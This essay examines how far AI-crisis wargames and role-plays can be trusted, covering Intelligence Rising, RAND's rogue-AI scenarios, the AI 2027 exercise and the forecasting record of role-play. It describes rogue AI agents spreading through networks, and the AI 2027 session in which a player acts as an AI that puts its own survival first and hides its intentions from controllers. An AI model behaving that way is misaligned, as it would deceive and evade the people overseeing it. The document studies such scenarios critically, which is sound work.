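This counts in the designers' favor, because they published their assumption before most of the events and could not have fitted it to them afterwards. The game was a better guide to the next four years than the expectations of anyone who dismissed it in 2020 because its technology moved too fast. If players did leave expecting faster progress, their expectations had shifted in the right direction.

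Intelligence Rising's designers have judged their own game, but their judgment is much weaker evidence than the flight tests used to check a simulator, which have a separate tolerance for each measurement. The designers assess the game as a whole and do not score it against a list of dated predictions. Their judgment also covers only the first few years of progress, while the most important events in the game happen at the top of its technology tree.

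The designers also picked this pace for its effect on players, so its accuracy doesn't show that they are good at estimating such things. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because their sincere estimate was less accurate. The game's other assumptions, such as the odds in the final safety roll or how a government reacts when it falls behind, presumably reflect the same few people's sincere estimates. A game can be right about the speed of AI progress but wrong about how states respond to it.

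The game also missed some developments in those years. It concentrated on large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while smaller companies produced many of the leading systems. Start-ups appeared in the game only as outside shocks, although the designers had included Microsoft mainly because of its investment in OpenAI, then a much smaller company. The designers had allowed for an explosion of popular AI products in general, but ChatGPT still surprised them.

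News coverage has claimed more for the game than its designers did. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) said the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition leading to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The game has not validated that alarm in the sense that matters for a simulator, though the alarm may be justified. Its setting for how fast the technology advances has held up, but only by the designers' own assessment. The game's only evidence on whether competition would lead real companies to deploy unsafe systems is the behaviour of players acting as company leaders.

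### RAND's "Day After" games

RAND's games rely much less on dice and improvisation. A session lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has ten to sixteen players. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith and colleagues describe, the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the President. The second turn repeats this with a new briefing, usually about a worse situation. After the players review their first decisions, some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented or softened it.

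Nobody works out what the players' recommendations would have achieved. If they advise the President to isolate a group of data centres, they never find out whether that would have stopped the AI agents. One advantage over Intelligence Rising is that a facilitator who doesn't rule on an action cannot give players false confidence in it. But players get no practice in adjusting to the results of their decisions, which is much of what a pilot does in a simulator.

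Girven, who helps run the series, claims that the games "inject structured feedback" into a largely speculative area of policy. The idea comes from Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication. A thermostat gets feedback in Wiener's sense because it measures the temperature of the room it is heating. RAND's players learn how their colleagues react to a proposal, which can be useful, but nothing in the games responds as rogue AI agents or a damaged power grid would.

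The script contains all the assumptions about AI. The scenario takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, when AI agents have become able to spread through the world's computer systems, and players have to assume that technology and world politics have otherwise changed little. The writers don't assign odds to whether the agents will be safe. They decide in advance that the agents are unsafe and will not communicate, and they also decide what the agents can do, which includes taking control of factories. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what form a loss of control would take, but they chose to focus on it because the potential harm is so large.

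Some of the findings depend heavily on these choices. Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread so far, so the government had to prepare in advance. Smith and colleagues connect this conclusion to how far the agents had spread in the scenario. If the writers had made the agents slower or easier to detect, players might have cared more about responding quickly and less about building backup systems beforehand.

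The finding about attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack, is more reliable because it does not depend on exactly how capable the AI agents are. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to respond forcefully enough to deter or prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want China in an international coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so the players needed to know who was behind the attack before choosing a response. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

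In the two runs that discussed what to tell the public, some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that this could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. In one run, players pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks that their coordination plans relied on.

The four simulated committees differed a good deal from each other and from a real one. According to Smith and colleagues' figures, they had 50 members in total, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff. All 11 players in the last run came from this group, but 33 of the 39 players in the first three runs were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Including a range of people makes sense for collecting ideas, but it is less useful for learning how experienced officials would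 behave. The last run is probably the best guide to that.

RAND says it has run hundreds of such simulations, though its published reports cover smaller sets. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. RAND also reports on 26 games that used five scenarios, including an energy crisis in Europe and another on the Korean Peninsula, and on 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios. These figures shouldn't be added together, because the reports may count some of the same games. The dates overlap, and one scenario, about business and civil society, appears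 in both sets of 26.

The findings in the economic report are several steps removed from the games. Notetakers filled in a standard template during each game, an internal AI tool combined the notes, and researchers reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. This repetition shows that the worry is widespread among the former officials, business leaders and policy experts who took part. But the games don't count as 26 separate pieces of evidence for the forecast, because the players were responding to scenarios in which AI had already disrupted the economy.

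The exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran with German, Dutch and French officials use the same two-turn method. RAND Europe developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly funded and promoted FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company means admitting its mistake. In the first turn, the government has some influence over the developer. In the second, the government loses that influence when a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, which anyone can download and run.

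The officials asked for independent experts who could evaluate AI models, because they had been forced to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. This may be good advice, but the scenario's writers had made independent evaluation unavailable. The officials also wanted governments to agree in advance on what counts as a national crisis. The exercise provides better evidence for this recommendation, because the officials spent much of their time arguing about what they were facing instead of responding to it. Although the attacks were fictional, the officials did lose that time, and a government without agreed thresholds could easily do the same in a real emergency.

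### The AI 2027 exercise

AI 2027, a report by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, predicts superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In the forecast, progress accelerates because AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their successors. The report describes two endings, one of them disastrous. The group also runs an exercise in which players take the main roles and can reach other endings.

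Steven Adler, an AI researcher, took part in a session with about a dozen people. One played the US President, another the Chief of Staff, and a third everyone who works on AI safety, while Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a three-to-four-hour session in which players also represent China, the press and the public. The facilitator plays "Reality", which is everything the players don't control, and rolls dice when the result of an action is uncertain. Everyone is supposed to act as their character realistically would, so that the group constructs the most plausible future it can.

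Players in Adler's session cannot change the basic pace of progress, because the AI's abilities grow at the rate given in AI 2027. Players who doubt that forecast have to accept it for the session. The Montréal version starts in January 2028, when a company has just built an AI that matches its best engineers at coding. The original forecast already had superhuman AI by that date. The organisers have evidently moved the starting point later but kept the acceleration that follows, so a session still starts from the claim that sceptics dispute most. The exercise can help people think about what to do if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, but it cannot show whether that will happen.

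The AI 2027 exercise also uses dice to decide whether the AI is safe, but at the start of the game. Adler rolled for his character's values and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose. Rolling at the start is more useful than a single roll at the end, as in Intelligence Rising, where an unsafe AI mostly means a bad closing story. In the AI 2027 exercise, a person plays the unsafe AI for several hours, hides its intentions if that seems wise, and reacts when the other players try to control it. The organisers still had to decide which sets of values the dice could produce and how likely each one was.

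The AI's abilities are the hardest part to represent. Adler, who played the AI, points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have devised better plans than any of his, so the exercise may make the AI too easy to beat. But the facilitator also has to judge whether plans that rely on nonexistent technology would work, and generous rulings could make the AI too powerful, so nobody knows which error is larger. Adler felt that the role had shown him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, but it showed him only what he would do with those goals, which may be quite different from what an AI would do.

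### What players learn, and how organisers know

Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who made Intelligence Rising, give the fullest account of what players take away. They report that people can change their beliefs about AI substantially in a game. Players came to accept that AI might transform society, and could discuss the idea openly in professional groups that might otherwise have found it too speculative. They paid more attention to cybersecurity and computing power. Many became humbler about planning after other teams wrecked their strategies, and some better understood the pressures on governments and companies they had previously judged from outside.

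These effects are plausible, but the researchers call them "facilitator impressions", formed while talking to players during and immediately after the games. Facilitators relying on such impressions can easily mistake a change in the game for a change in the player. For example, they noticed that players worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first few turns, and about catastrophic risks later. They take this as a sign that the game broadens players' perspectives. But the technology tree puts more dangerous systems into the later turns, so players would have had to talk about catastrophes by then whether or not they had become more worried about real ones.

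The facilitators' memories are also an imperfect record. They were supposed to fill in a form after each game, but did so for only 17 of the 43. They had also written a client report for about a quarter of the games. When they wrote up their findings, Alexander Saeri, a colleague who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators a summary of the forms that facilitator had filled in. Each then listed lessons separately before the three compared and grouped them. This guarded against one person's recollections dominating, but the three accounts were still not independent, because all three men had helped to design the game and had been exchanging lessons about it for years.

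In the same paper they announced a separate study, by Lara Mani and others, that would use surveys and interviews to assess the effect on players more rigorously. Mani had helped design the online version. The feedback Avin and colleagues reported in 2020 was mostly about satisfaction. Most players said they would like to play again, and many wanted to read more about the subject. This is encouraging for a teaching tool, since people who enjoy a subject may go on to study it, but it doesn't show what players learned during the game.

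The best-documented change of mind is that of the facilitators, who report that after running the games for several years they were much more worried that a race to build AI could lead to direct military conflict. They were also more willing to accept China "winning" such a race, particularly if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. One reason was that players in the role of the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI. But the facilitators were watching mostly Western players imagine how China would behave, in a game the facilitators had designed themselves. Their experience is good evidence that repeated exercises can persuade thoughtful people, but much weaker evidence that the new beliefs are correct.

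RAND's reports mostly address questions other than whether games make players better at handling crises. For the Robot Insurgency games, Smith and colleagues' evidence is notes on what players said. They did not measure what players knew or how well they made decisions before and after the games. The notes can support a claim such as "players in all four games wanted a way to talk privately with China about a rogue AI", but not a claim that the same people would now handle a crisis better.

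Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with changes. In some future runs, players may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the government may have already invested in protecting critical infrastructure. Comparing these runs with the first four could show whether such capabilities change what players recommend. The scenario's writers would still have to decide how well the capabilities work against the AI agents.

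## What can stand in for ground truth when the event has never happened?

Shortly before Apollo 11 launched in July 1969, instructors in Houston ran a simulated Moon landing and made the lander's computer display an alarm code that the flight controllers did not recognise. Steve Bales, the guidance controller, called an abort. In the debrief, the instructors told the team that the abort was a mistake, because the computer was overloaded but still doing everything needed to land. Gene Kranz, the flight director, had the team work out a rule for every such alarm, and Jack Garman, an engineer who supported Bales, kept a handwritten list. On 20 July, the computer displayed a closely related alarm during the real descent. Garman and Bales knew what it meant, and the crew went on to land.

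Nobody could compare that rehearsal as a whole with a real landing, because there had never been one, but the important parts were familiar. The computer's designers had built it to drop less urgent jobs when it ran out of time, so they could say how it would behave. The controllers used the procedures and chain of command that they would use on the day. When the instructors said that the abort was unnecessary, they were reporting a fact about a real machine. The rehearsal had not included the unneeded radar signals that largely caused the real overload, but the instructors did not have to foresee them because the right response was the same.

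Games about nuclear crises had much less evidence to build on. The American officials and academics who played them during the Cold War had a fair idea of what a warhead would do to a city, but they mostly wanted to know how governments would behave, such as whether a President would fire first or Moscow would back down. In the 1960s Robert Levine, an analyst at RAND, was sceptical that games could show how a real crisis would go. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run games about Berlin for senior officials, defended them. He argued that people cannot list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent in a game may well do one of those things. Both men could be right, because a surprising move in a game shows that somebody would think of it, but not how likely Moscow would be to make it.

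The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records from these games and reported in 2018 that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This is good evidence about the sort of people who advised American Presidents, but weaker evidence about Soviet leaders, because Americans played those roles too.

### Five kinds of not knowing

Hanley's scale helps show why the Apollo rehearsal was so much easier to trust. Rubel describes its five levels, which Hanley calls kinds of indeterminacy. The examples in the table are partly his.

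| Indeterminacy | What people don't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing important, so engineers can calculate the answer | How far a given rudder movement turns an aircraft |
| Statistical | The starting situation, although they know the odds and the effects of acting | Where a submarine is hiding |
| Stochastic | The result of an action, which varies by chance | Whether a missile hits a ship |
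| Strategic | What the other players will choose | Whether a rival government retaliates |
| Structural | Significant elements of the problem itself | What an AI system that nobody controls could do |

A flight with a failed engine belongs mostly in the first two rows, because the aerodynamics are known and the uncertainty is about things like the wind and the moment of failure. A battle adds the third and fourth rows, because weapons miss and the enemy commander makes his own choices. Rubel puts warfare in general in the last row, because much about a war is poorly understood before it starts. An AI crisis belongs there too, probably further into it than a battle, since officers can study earlier battles.

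Still, questions about a single event can belong in different rows. In an AI crisis, whether a minister may legally close a data centre has a definite answer that a lawyer can look up. Whether China would share information about the attack is a strategic question, and what the AI would do next is a structural one. An exercise mixes these questions, and what players learn about one may be much more reliable than what they learn about another.

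### When a model can be validated

Two RAND researchers, Hodges and Dewar, in *Is it you or your model talking?*, proposed a framework for deciding when anyone can validate a model at all. DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi (2020), in *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models*, list its four conditions:

1. People can observe and measure the situation that the model represents.
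2. The situation keeps the same causal structure over time.
3. It also stays the same when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. People can collect ample data for testing the model's predictions.

Within the range where test pilots have flown the aircraft, a flight simulator meets these conditions well. The pilots can measure how the aircraft responds to the rudder and repeat the manoeuvre as often as they like, and the response does not change from year to year or with political events.

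DeCarolis and colleagues apply the conditions to models that project energy use and prices over several decades, and conclude that the models fail the first three. Checking a 30-year projection would take 30 years, by which time it would be useless for planning. New technology and changing national priorities alter how the economy works, and the models leave out wars and major breakthroughs. Researchers who have compared old projections with what happened have generally found little forecasting skill.

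The model of the world behind an AI exercise also fails the fourth condition, whereas energy modellers have decades of price data. Smaller incidents with real AI agents can supply data about parts of a scenario, but not about a week like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency. Even a real crisis on that scale would not fully solve the problem, because of the second condition. The next crisis would probably involve more capable AI systems and governments that had changed their plans after the first.

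In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true, because natural systems are open and something outside the model can always affect the result. In their example, a person says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was an honest account of her plans, but incomplete.

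A successful prediction does not prove that a model is correct, because different models can produce the same correct output and two errors in one model can cancel out unnoticed. Modellers also often adjust a model until it fits past data, which makes a good fit weaker evidence. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater studies in which researchers later checked the models' forecasts and found that none had been accurate.

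Taken strictly, this argument also applies to flight simulators, since real aircraft fly through real weather, so it can't justify treating all unverified models alike. Oreskes and colleagues say that confirmation comes in degrees, and that more numerous and more varied observations confirm a model more strongly. An airline's simulator has a great deal of confirmation and an AI exercise has very little, a difference large enough to determine how much anyone should rely on the results.

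Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, defines validation by purpose, so the key question is whether a model is adequate for the work at hand. Oreskes and colleagues object to such definitions in discussing a planned nuclear waste site, where a model "adequate" for meeting a regulation is little comfort if the regulation is inadequate. Hodges's definition seems more practical, but the objection is serious where nobody can check the standard. In aviation, trained pilots' performance can reveal that a standard is too loose, but the organisers of an AI exercise choose its purpose and usually also judge whether the exercise was good enough for it.

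### Approval, consistency and checked parts

When there is no real event for comparison, organisers commonly rely on expert approval. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, report on a working group of experienced wargamers whose definition of a valid game included the sponsor's acceptance of it as valid. They rightly called the definition insufficient, because a sponsor can accept a bad game. They also warn that wargaming shares three features with nearly all cases of scientific fraud: people think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce the result exactly. These risk factors don't show that any particular game is dishonest, but they are good reasons not to let the sponsor certify it.

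Independent experts are more useful. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, recommend making an uncertain model explainable to specialists to help validate it. Specialists can then spot mistaken assumptions. How much this helps depends on the source of their knowledge. Someone who has managed blackouts can say that restarting a power station takes longer than the script allows. Nobody has comparable experience of a superhuman AI, so an expert who approves the script's account of how one behaves is only adding another opinion to the writers' own.

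Collecting more opinions doesn't necessarily fix this. Rubel describes a large military organisation that combined findings from many wargames and gave more weight to those that came up more often. The system mostly recorded the comments of senior experts, and the same people tended to attend game after game, so one expert could make a favourite idea look like a repeated finding. DeCarolis and colleagues similarly argue that agreement between energy models is only weak support for their results, because none of the models has been checked against the real outcome.

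Internal consistency is another substitute, and a necessary one. A scenario in which AI agents destroy every network and then coordinate over those networks contradicts itself. Players can find such faults, as RAND's players did when they noticed that their plans relied on telephones the AI had probably compromised. But the Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017) rejects consistency as a form of validation, along with correct computer code and one person's military judgment. It considers a combat model valid only when the model reliably reproduces the results of historical battles: which side succeeded, how fast each side lost soldiers and how fast it advanced. By that standard, coherence alone does not validate a story about an AI crisis, and Oreskes and colleagues similarly compare a model to a novel, which can ring true without being real.

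Outsiders can at least check what a model assumes. DeCarolis and colleagues want energy modellers to publish their code and data so that others can rerun the analysis, find errors and change the assumptions. Exercise organisers could similarly publish their scripts, odds and facilitators' rulings. Sceptics could then check whether a conclusion holds under different odds, although this would not show that the original odds were right.

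The most promising substitute is to check the parts of a scenario individually, as the Apollo programme did. Instead of guessing, an organiser can find out how long a real data centre takes to shut down, which official has to sign the order, and whether a current AI model can copy itself in a controlled test.

However, a simulation built from believable parts can still behave unrealistically. Hodges describes research by Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa on simple combat models with rules such as "Blue withdraws if Red's advantage exceeds a certain ratio". Each rule was believable, but together they made the outcome of the fighting swing wildly after minute changes to the inputs, which was not what anyone believed about combat. American Airlines' wake-turbulence exercise had a similar weakness, because engineers had checked the aircraft model but somebody had made up the roll it was responding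 to.

NASA had also tested many of the combinations. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back, supported by the same mission control. Only the last stretch was entirely new. In an AI crisis, most of the event would consist of untested combinations, including how fast agents spread while officials argue, how a rival government interprets a shutdown, and how the agents respond to the shutdown.

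### Uses that don't require validation

Hodges calls a model "bad" if data contradict it, if it is grossly implausible in some respect, or if it is conjectural, with no good data for or against it. He counts most military combat models as bad. He still finds six legitimate uses for bad models, and each use needs its own test.

Two uses of a bad model have little to do with exercises. It can help people organise their data, and it can run inside an automatic system as long as somebody measures whether the system works. The US Air Force scheduled repairs with a program whose assumptions about how often parts fail were false, but that didn't matter if the right parts came back on time.

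A bad model can also help sell an idea, as an architect's scale model helps sell a building. The seller only has to believe in the idea's benefits and make clear that the model is an illustration. Many AI exercises could meet this standard. Citing one as evidence for the idea it was built to illustrate is a misuse.

A model used for training can be deliberately unrealistic. Some railway simulators replaced the telegraph poles passing the side windows with a zebra pattern, because simulated poles flickered at certain speeds and distracted the trainees. The measure of success was whether trainees learned to drive the engine. Organisers of an AI exercise could defend an unrealistic timetable in the same way if they could show that players learned the intended skill.

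Hodges is stricter about models that are supposed to give insight. He writes that "A bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". Its results follow from its own assumptions, so they are useful only if they lead someone to look at the world. He describes a retired Air Force pilot who said the combat simulation JANUS gave him his first chance to attack a column of tanks. Hodges asks whether the pilot was learning about real tanks or only about the modeller's version of them.

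He also suggests, slightly facetiously, that instead of using the expensive combat model, researchers could have his 15-year-old nephew fill in the numbers on their charts, then keep any set they could plausibly explain. The nephew would produce more nonsense but cost far less per chart, and researchers would need outside evidence for a good idea from either source. The comparison undersells a careful exercise, in which experienced people react to each other and reject absurdities as they go. Their ideas should be better on average, but they still need checking.

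The remaining use is what Hodges calls an *a fortiori* argument, in which a conclusion that holds in the model should hold even more strongly in reality because the model's errors are known to run against it. If an exotic weapon performs badly in JANUS, where equipment works as advertised, it would presumably do worse in real combat, where equipment breaks.

Rubel reports that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. In Cold War games, for example, they often lost amphibious groups by leaving them in exposed positions. If this bias extends to nuclear weapons, it strengthens Pauly's finding that players were reluctant to use them, because real leaders should be even more reluctant. That assumption is weak, though. An official may hold back in a game to avoid looking reckless in front of colleagues, and no player feels the pressure on a President whose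 own cities are burning.

The same reasoning applies to Intelligence Rising. Its teams' failure to delay deployment doesn't show that real decision-makers would also fail, because the players' boldness could explain it. The groups that paused development earlier in the game are more informative, because they paused despite that boldness.

### Real, stand-in and invented replies

Some parts of a game, such as the orders that pass between staffs in separate rooms, don't need validation because they are not simulated. Rubel thinks researchers can treat what they learn from this communication as experimental data, although a single run is a very small experiment. Researchers have also run simple games repeatedly for this purpose and obtained proper statistics. In another game, the US military services discovered that none of their real budgets included enough for suppressing enemy air defences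 to support an early airborne assault in the fictional scenario. Rubel calls this usable intelligence.

Players in an AI exercise get some replies like these and some that somebody made up. For example, an official might suspect that a dangerous AI is running in a commercial data centre, order her agency to disconnect it, and get three replies. A government lawyer at the table tells her that the agency has no legal power to do so. The player representing a rival country with companies that use the data centre treats the order as an attack and retaliates. Then the facilitator announces that the AI had copied itself elsewhere an hour earlier.

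The lawyer's reply is real feedback. He could be mistaken, but anyone can check the statute, and if he is right, the agency has found a gap that it can ask the legislature to close. That lesson holds even if AI systems never behave as the scenario supposes. Any lesson from the 40 minutes the official spent finding out whom to ask also holds, provided her agency would have sought the advice the same way in a real emergency.

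A role-player chose the rival's retaliation, and he isn't the person who would make that choice in a crisis. His move shows that a shutdown can look hostile from outside, which the official may never have considered. The real government might respond differently, and how far to trust a role-player's choice as a prediction depends partly on how well role-players have matched real decisions in the past. The player's reasons are often more useful than his move. If he retaliated because nobody had warned him, diplomats can ask whether a suitable hotline exists.

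Organisers can make stand-ins more informative by varying their instructions. Rubel suggests scripting the outlook of an enemy leadership, having players act within it, and repeating the game with a different outlook. If the rival retaliates when its leaders fear a coup but not when they feel secure, the official has learned to look out for that fear, although the result still depends on the script.

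The facilitator invented his reply. He may have based it on a careful reading of AI research, or he may have wanted a more dramatic second half. Either way, if the official leaves believing that disconnecting a data centre comes too late, she is relying on his ruling, not on a real outcome.

She can still learn what her decision depends on. Suppose disconnecting the data centre would do damage *C*, for instance by cutting off hospital records, but would prevent a larger damage *L* if the AI had not yet copied itself. If *p* is the probability that it hasn't, and the shutdown achieves nothing otherwise, the order is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If the AI could do 20 times as much damage as the shutdown, she should give the order even with only a one in ten chance of being in time. If it could do only twice as much, she would need better than even odds.

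The exercise cannot supply *p*, because the facilitator effectively set it to zero and another facilitator could have set it to one. Oreskes and colleagues consider this sort of "what if" question a good use for a model that nobody can verify, because it shows where people most need more evidence. The official now has a reason to ask the data centre's operator how quickly it would notice from its logs that a very large file was leaving the building. Engineers can test that with a harmless file of the same size.

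## How well have wargames and role-plays matched later events?

Few people have tried to measure how often role-players choose what the governments they represent would choose. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, made the most systematic attempt. He had students act out real disputes without telling them how the disputes had ended, and counted how often they reached the real decision. Most of the other evidence comes from single games that became famous because something similar happened later.

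### Acting out disguised disputes

Green (2002) used six disputes in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Dutch artists wanted financial support from their government, American football players and team owners disagreed over how to share revenue, and nurses wanted higher pay. Managers at British Steel had competing interests in a decision about buying new plants. The electronics company Philco proposed selling its appliances through supermarkets. The board of Upjohn, a drug company, had to decide what to do about its drug Panalba.

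The researchers chose disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise, and most descriptions hid who was involved. British Steel, for example, became "Zenith". Green also asked people whether they recognised a dispute, and excluded a forecast from one person who did. However, one student recognised the British Steel case but could not remember what the company had decided, and an early version of the nurses' dispute used real names until someone objected to playing a real person.

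Each student first read a description of one role and adopted it, then read about the dispute. The students put on name badges, met the other parties and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. They then picked the closest match from a list of three to six possible decisions. Each group produced one forecast, although its members only had to behave as the artists or managers would, without predicting anything.

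Green compared these groups with students who read about the same disputes and predicted what would happen. He also e-mailed 558 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, and 21 sent forecasts. Averaged over the six disputes, the role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, the game theorists' forecasts 37% and the students' unaided predictions 28%, compared with 27% for picking at random.

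The game theorists did better than role-play only on Panalba, by 84% to 76%, where the role-players were all members of the company's board and nobody represented the consumers. J. Scott Armstrong, who had studied role-play before Green and supplied part of his data, recalculated the averages without Panalba in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). The game theorists then scored 28%, no better than chance, while role-play scored 61%. Leaving out a rival method's best result after seeing the scores is usually bad practice. Armstrong had some justification, because he had already suggested that role-play works best when the parties interact, but one exception among six disputes is weak evidence for that.

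### Objections and a second round

Several commentators, including the game theorists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. Green (2005) responded in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* by adding three disputes of types that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast. These were an employee's complaint about her pay grade, the telephone company Alltel's attempt to take over its smaller rival CenturyTel in 2001, and a 1975 dispute in which Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates and Iraq, short of water, moved towards war. The table shows how often each method picked the actual decision in these three disputes and the five earlier ones that involved interaction.

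| Dispute | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play | Number of role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% | 14 |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% | 10 |
| Appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% | 12 |
| Telephone takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% | 10 |
| British Steel's investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% | 17 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% | 10 |
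| Euphrates water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% | 10 |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% | 22 |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% | 105 in all |

The game theorists did better on the new disputes, averaging 39%, but role-play averaged 63% and beat them in all eight. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of that would be one half to the eighth power, or about one in 256. This probability is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of role-plays, 105, because ten groups acting out the same dispute provide evidence about only one dispute.

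The result surprised people interested in conflicts. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked their audiences to guess how accurate each method would be. Among the 77 usable replies, the median guess was 50% for game theorists and 40% for students in a role-play. People with direct experience of conflicts did not do much better than the game theorists. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's doctoral thesis (2003), reports that such experts were right about a third of the time when they used unaided judgment and 45% of the time when they worked systematically from similar past cases.

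Another objection was that the game theorists had not applied game theory. Green had economics students rate the game theorists' explanations of their forecasts, and the average score for using the theory was 2.2 out of 10. He replied that the game theorists knew what he was testing, so if they didn't use their theory, they presumably thought it useless here or too much trouble. He later accepted that nobody had tested formal models of these disputes. This hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a role-player, because role-play also beat chance and ordinary judgment.

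According to a student's review of the debate, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), the economist Gary Bolton argued that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory. A designer does have to work out who the parties are and what they could decide, but the researchers did this from press reports, interviews and a television documentary, which doesn't seem to need any formal theory.

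The lack of independent evidence is more serious. Armstrong reviewed the experiment favourably, but he had contributed results for four of the six disputes and had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if he answered reviewers' concerns reasonably. The figures in Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* (56% for role-play and 16% for expert opinion) come largely from the same earlier experiments, so they are not separate confirmation. In his 2002 reply to critics, *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work. In 2005, he could find no comparable research except his own and Armstrong's.

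The 62% also overstates how well role-play would foresee an open-ended crisis, because the players chose from a list that included the real decision. The researchers had compiled six of the eight lists after the dispute was over, and Green's description of the telephone takeover drew partly on an article published after the deal. This hindsight could make all the scores too high, but it should help every method about equally, so it doesn't explain why role-play did best. Scoring also required judgment. Green asked five people to rate the options against what had happened, and in three of the disputes, including the nurses' and the Euphrates cases, most of them thought that no option fully matched the real outcome.

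Running each role-play with several groups made the forecasts much more accurate. The most common outcome matched the real one in seven of the eight disputes. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the government gave in. Only four of the 14 groups reached that result, but nine others reached a similar one, so a minister who had seen them all would have expected to make concessions. Most wargame sponsors watch only one group, which gives a much less reliable forecast.

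A role-play result can also be useful without being the most common one. Before the International Institute of Forecasters negotiated journal royalties with the publisher Wiley, 42% of role-plays ended with the contract cancelled, while people using unaided judgment put the chance at 12%. Agreement was still the most common result in the role-plays, but the real talks ended in cancellation. Armstrong argues that a 42% chance of an expensive failure was a good reason to take precautions.

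### Guetzkow's simulated nations

Harold Guetzkow, a political scientist at Northwestern University, had earlier tried to compare a whole simulated world with the real one. In his Inter-Nation Simulation, which he began developing in the late 1950s, players governed invented countries. They divided resources between consumer goods and weapons, and formulas determined whether the public was satisfied enough to keep a leader in office. They could also trade, form alliances or go to war.

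In a 1968 essay, *Some Correspondences between Simulations and "Realities" in International Relations*, Guetzkow collected studies that compared simulation results with evidence about real states. He rated the correspondence in words, such as "much", "some" or "little", and considered the results encouraging overall.

These grades are much harder to interpret than Green's percentages. In one of the best-known experiments with the simulation, Richard Brody began with two blocs, each led by a nuclear power, and then let nuclear weapons spread to the other members. The blocs became less cohesive. A grader could call this a match because France, which tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, left NATO's military command in 1966, or a mismatch because Britain, which tested one in 1952, remained a close American ally.

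Without a rule for choosing the comparison, "some correspondence" could describe either case. Nobody can say how many of the better grades a poor simulation would have earned, because there was no equivalent of Green's chance score. Since Guetzkow had built theories of international relations into the formulas, the results could also be expected to agree somewhat with what scholars already believed.

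Wargames could in principle be held to the Dupuy Institute's stricter test for combat models, which is whether they can reproduce historical battles. In *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, Rohrer proposes that each student in a class play the same battle, so that the class can compare the spread of wins and losses with the real outcome. He reports no results, and each battle has only one real outcome to compare with that spread.

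### Games of naval war

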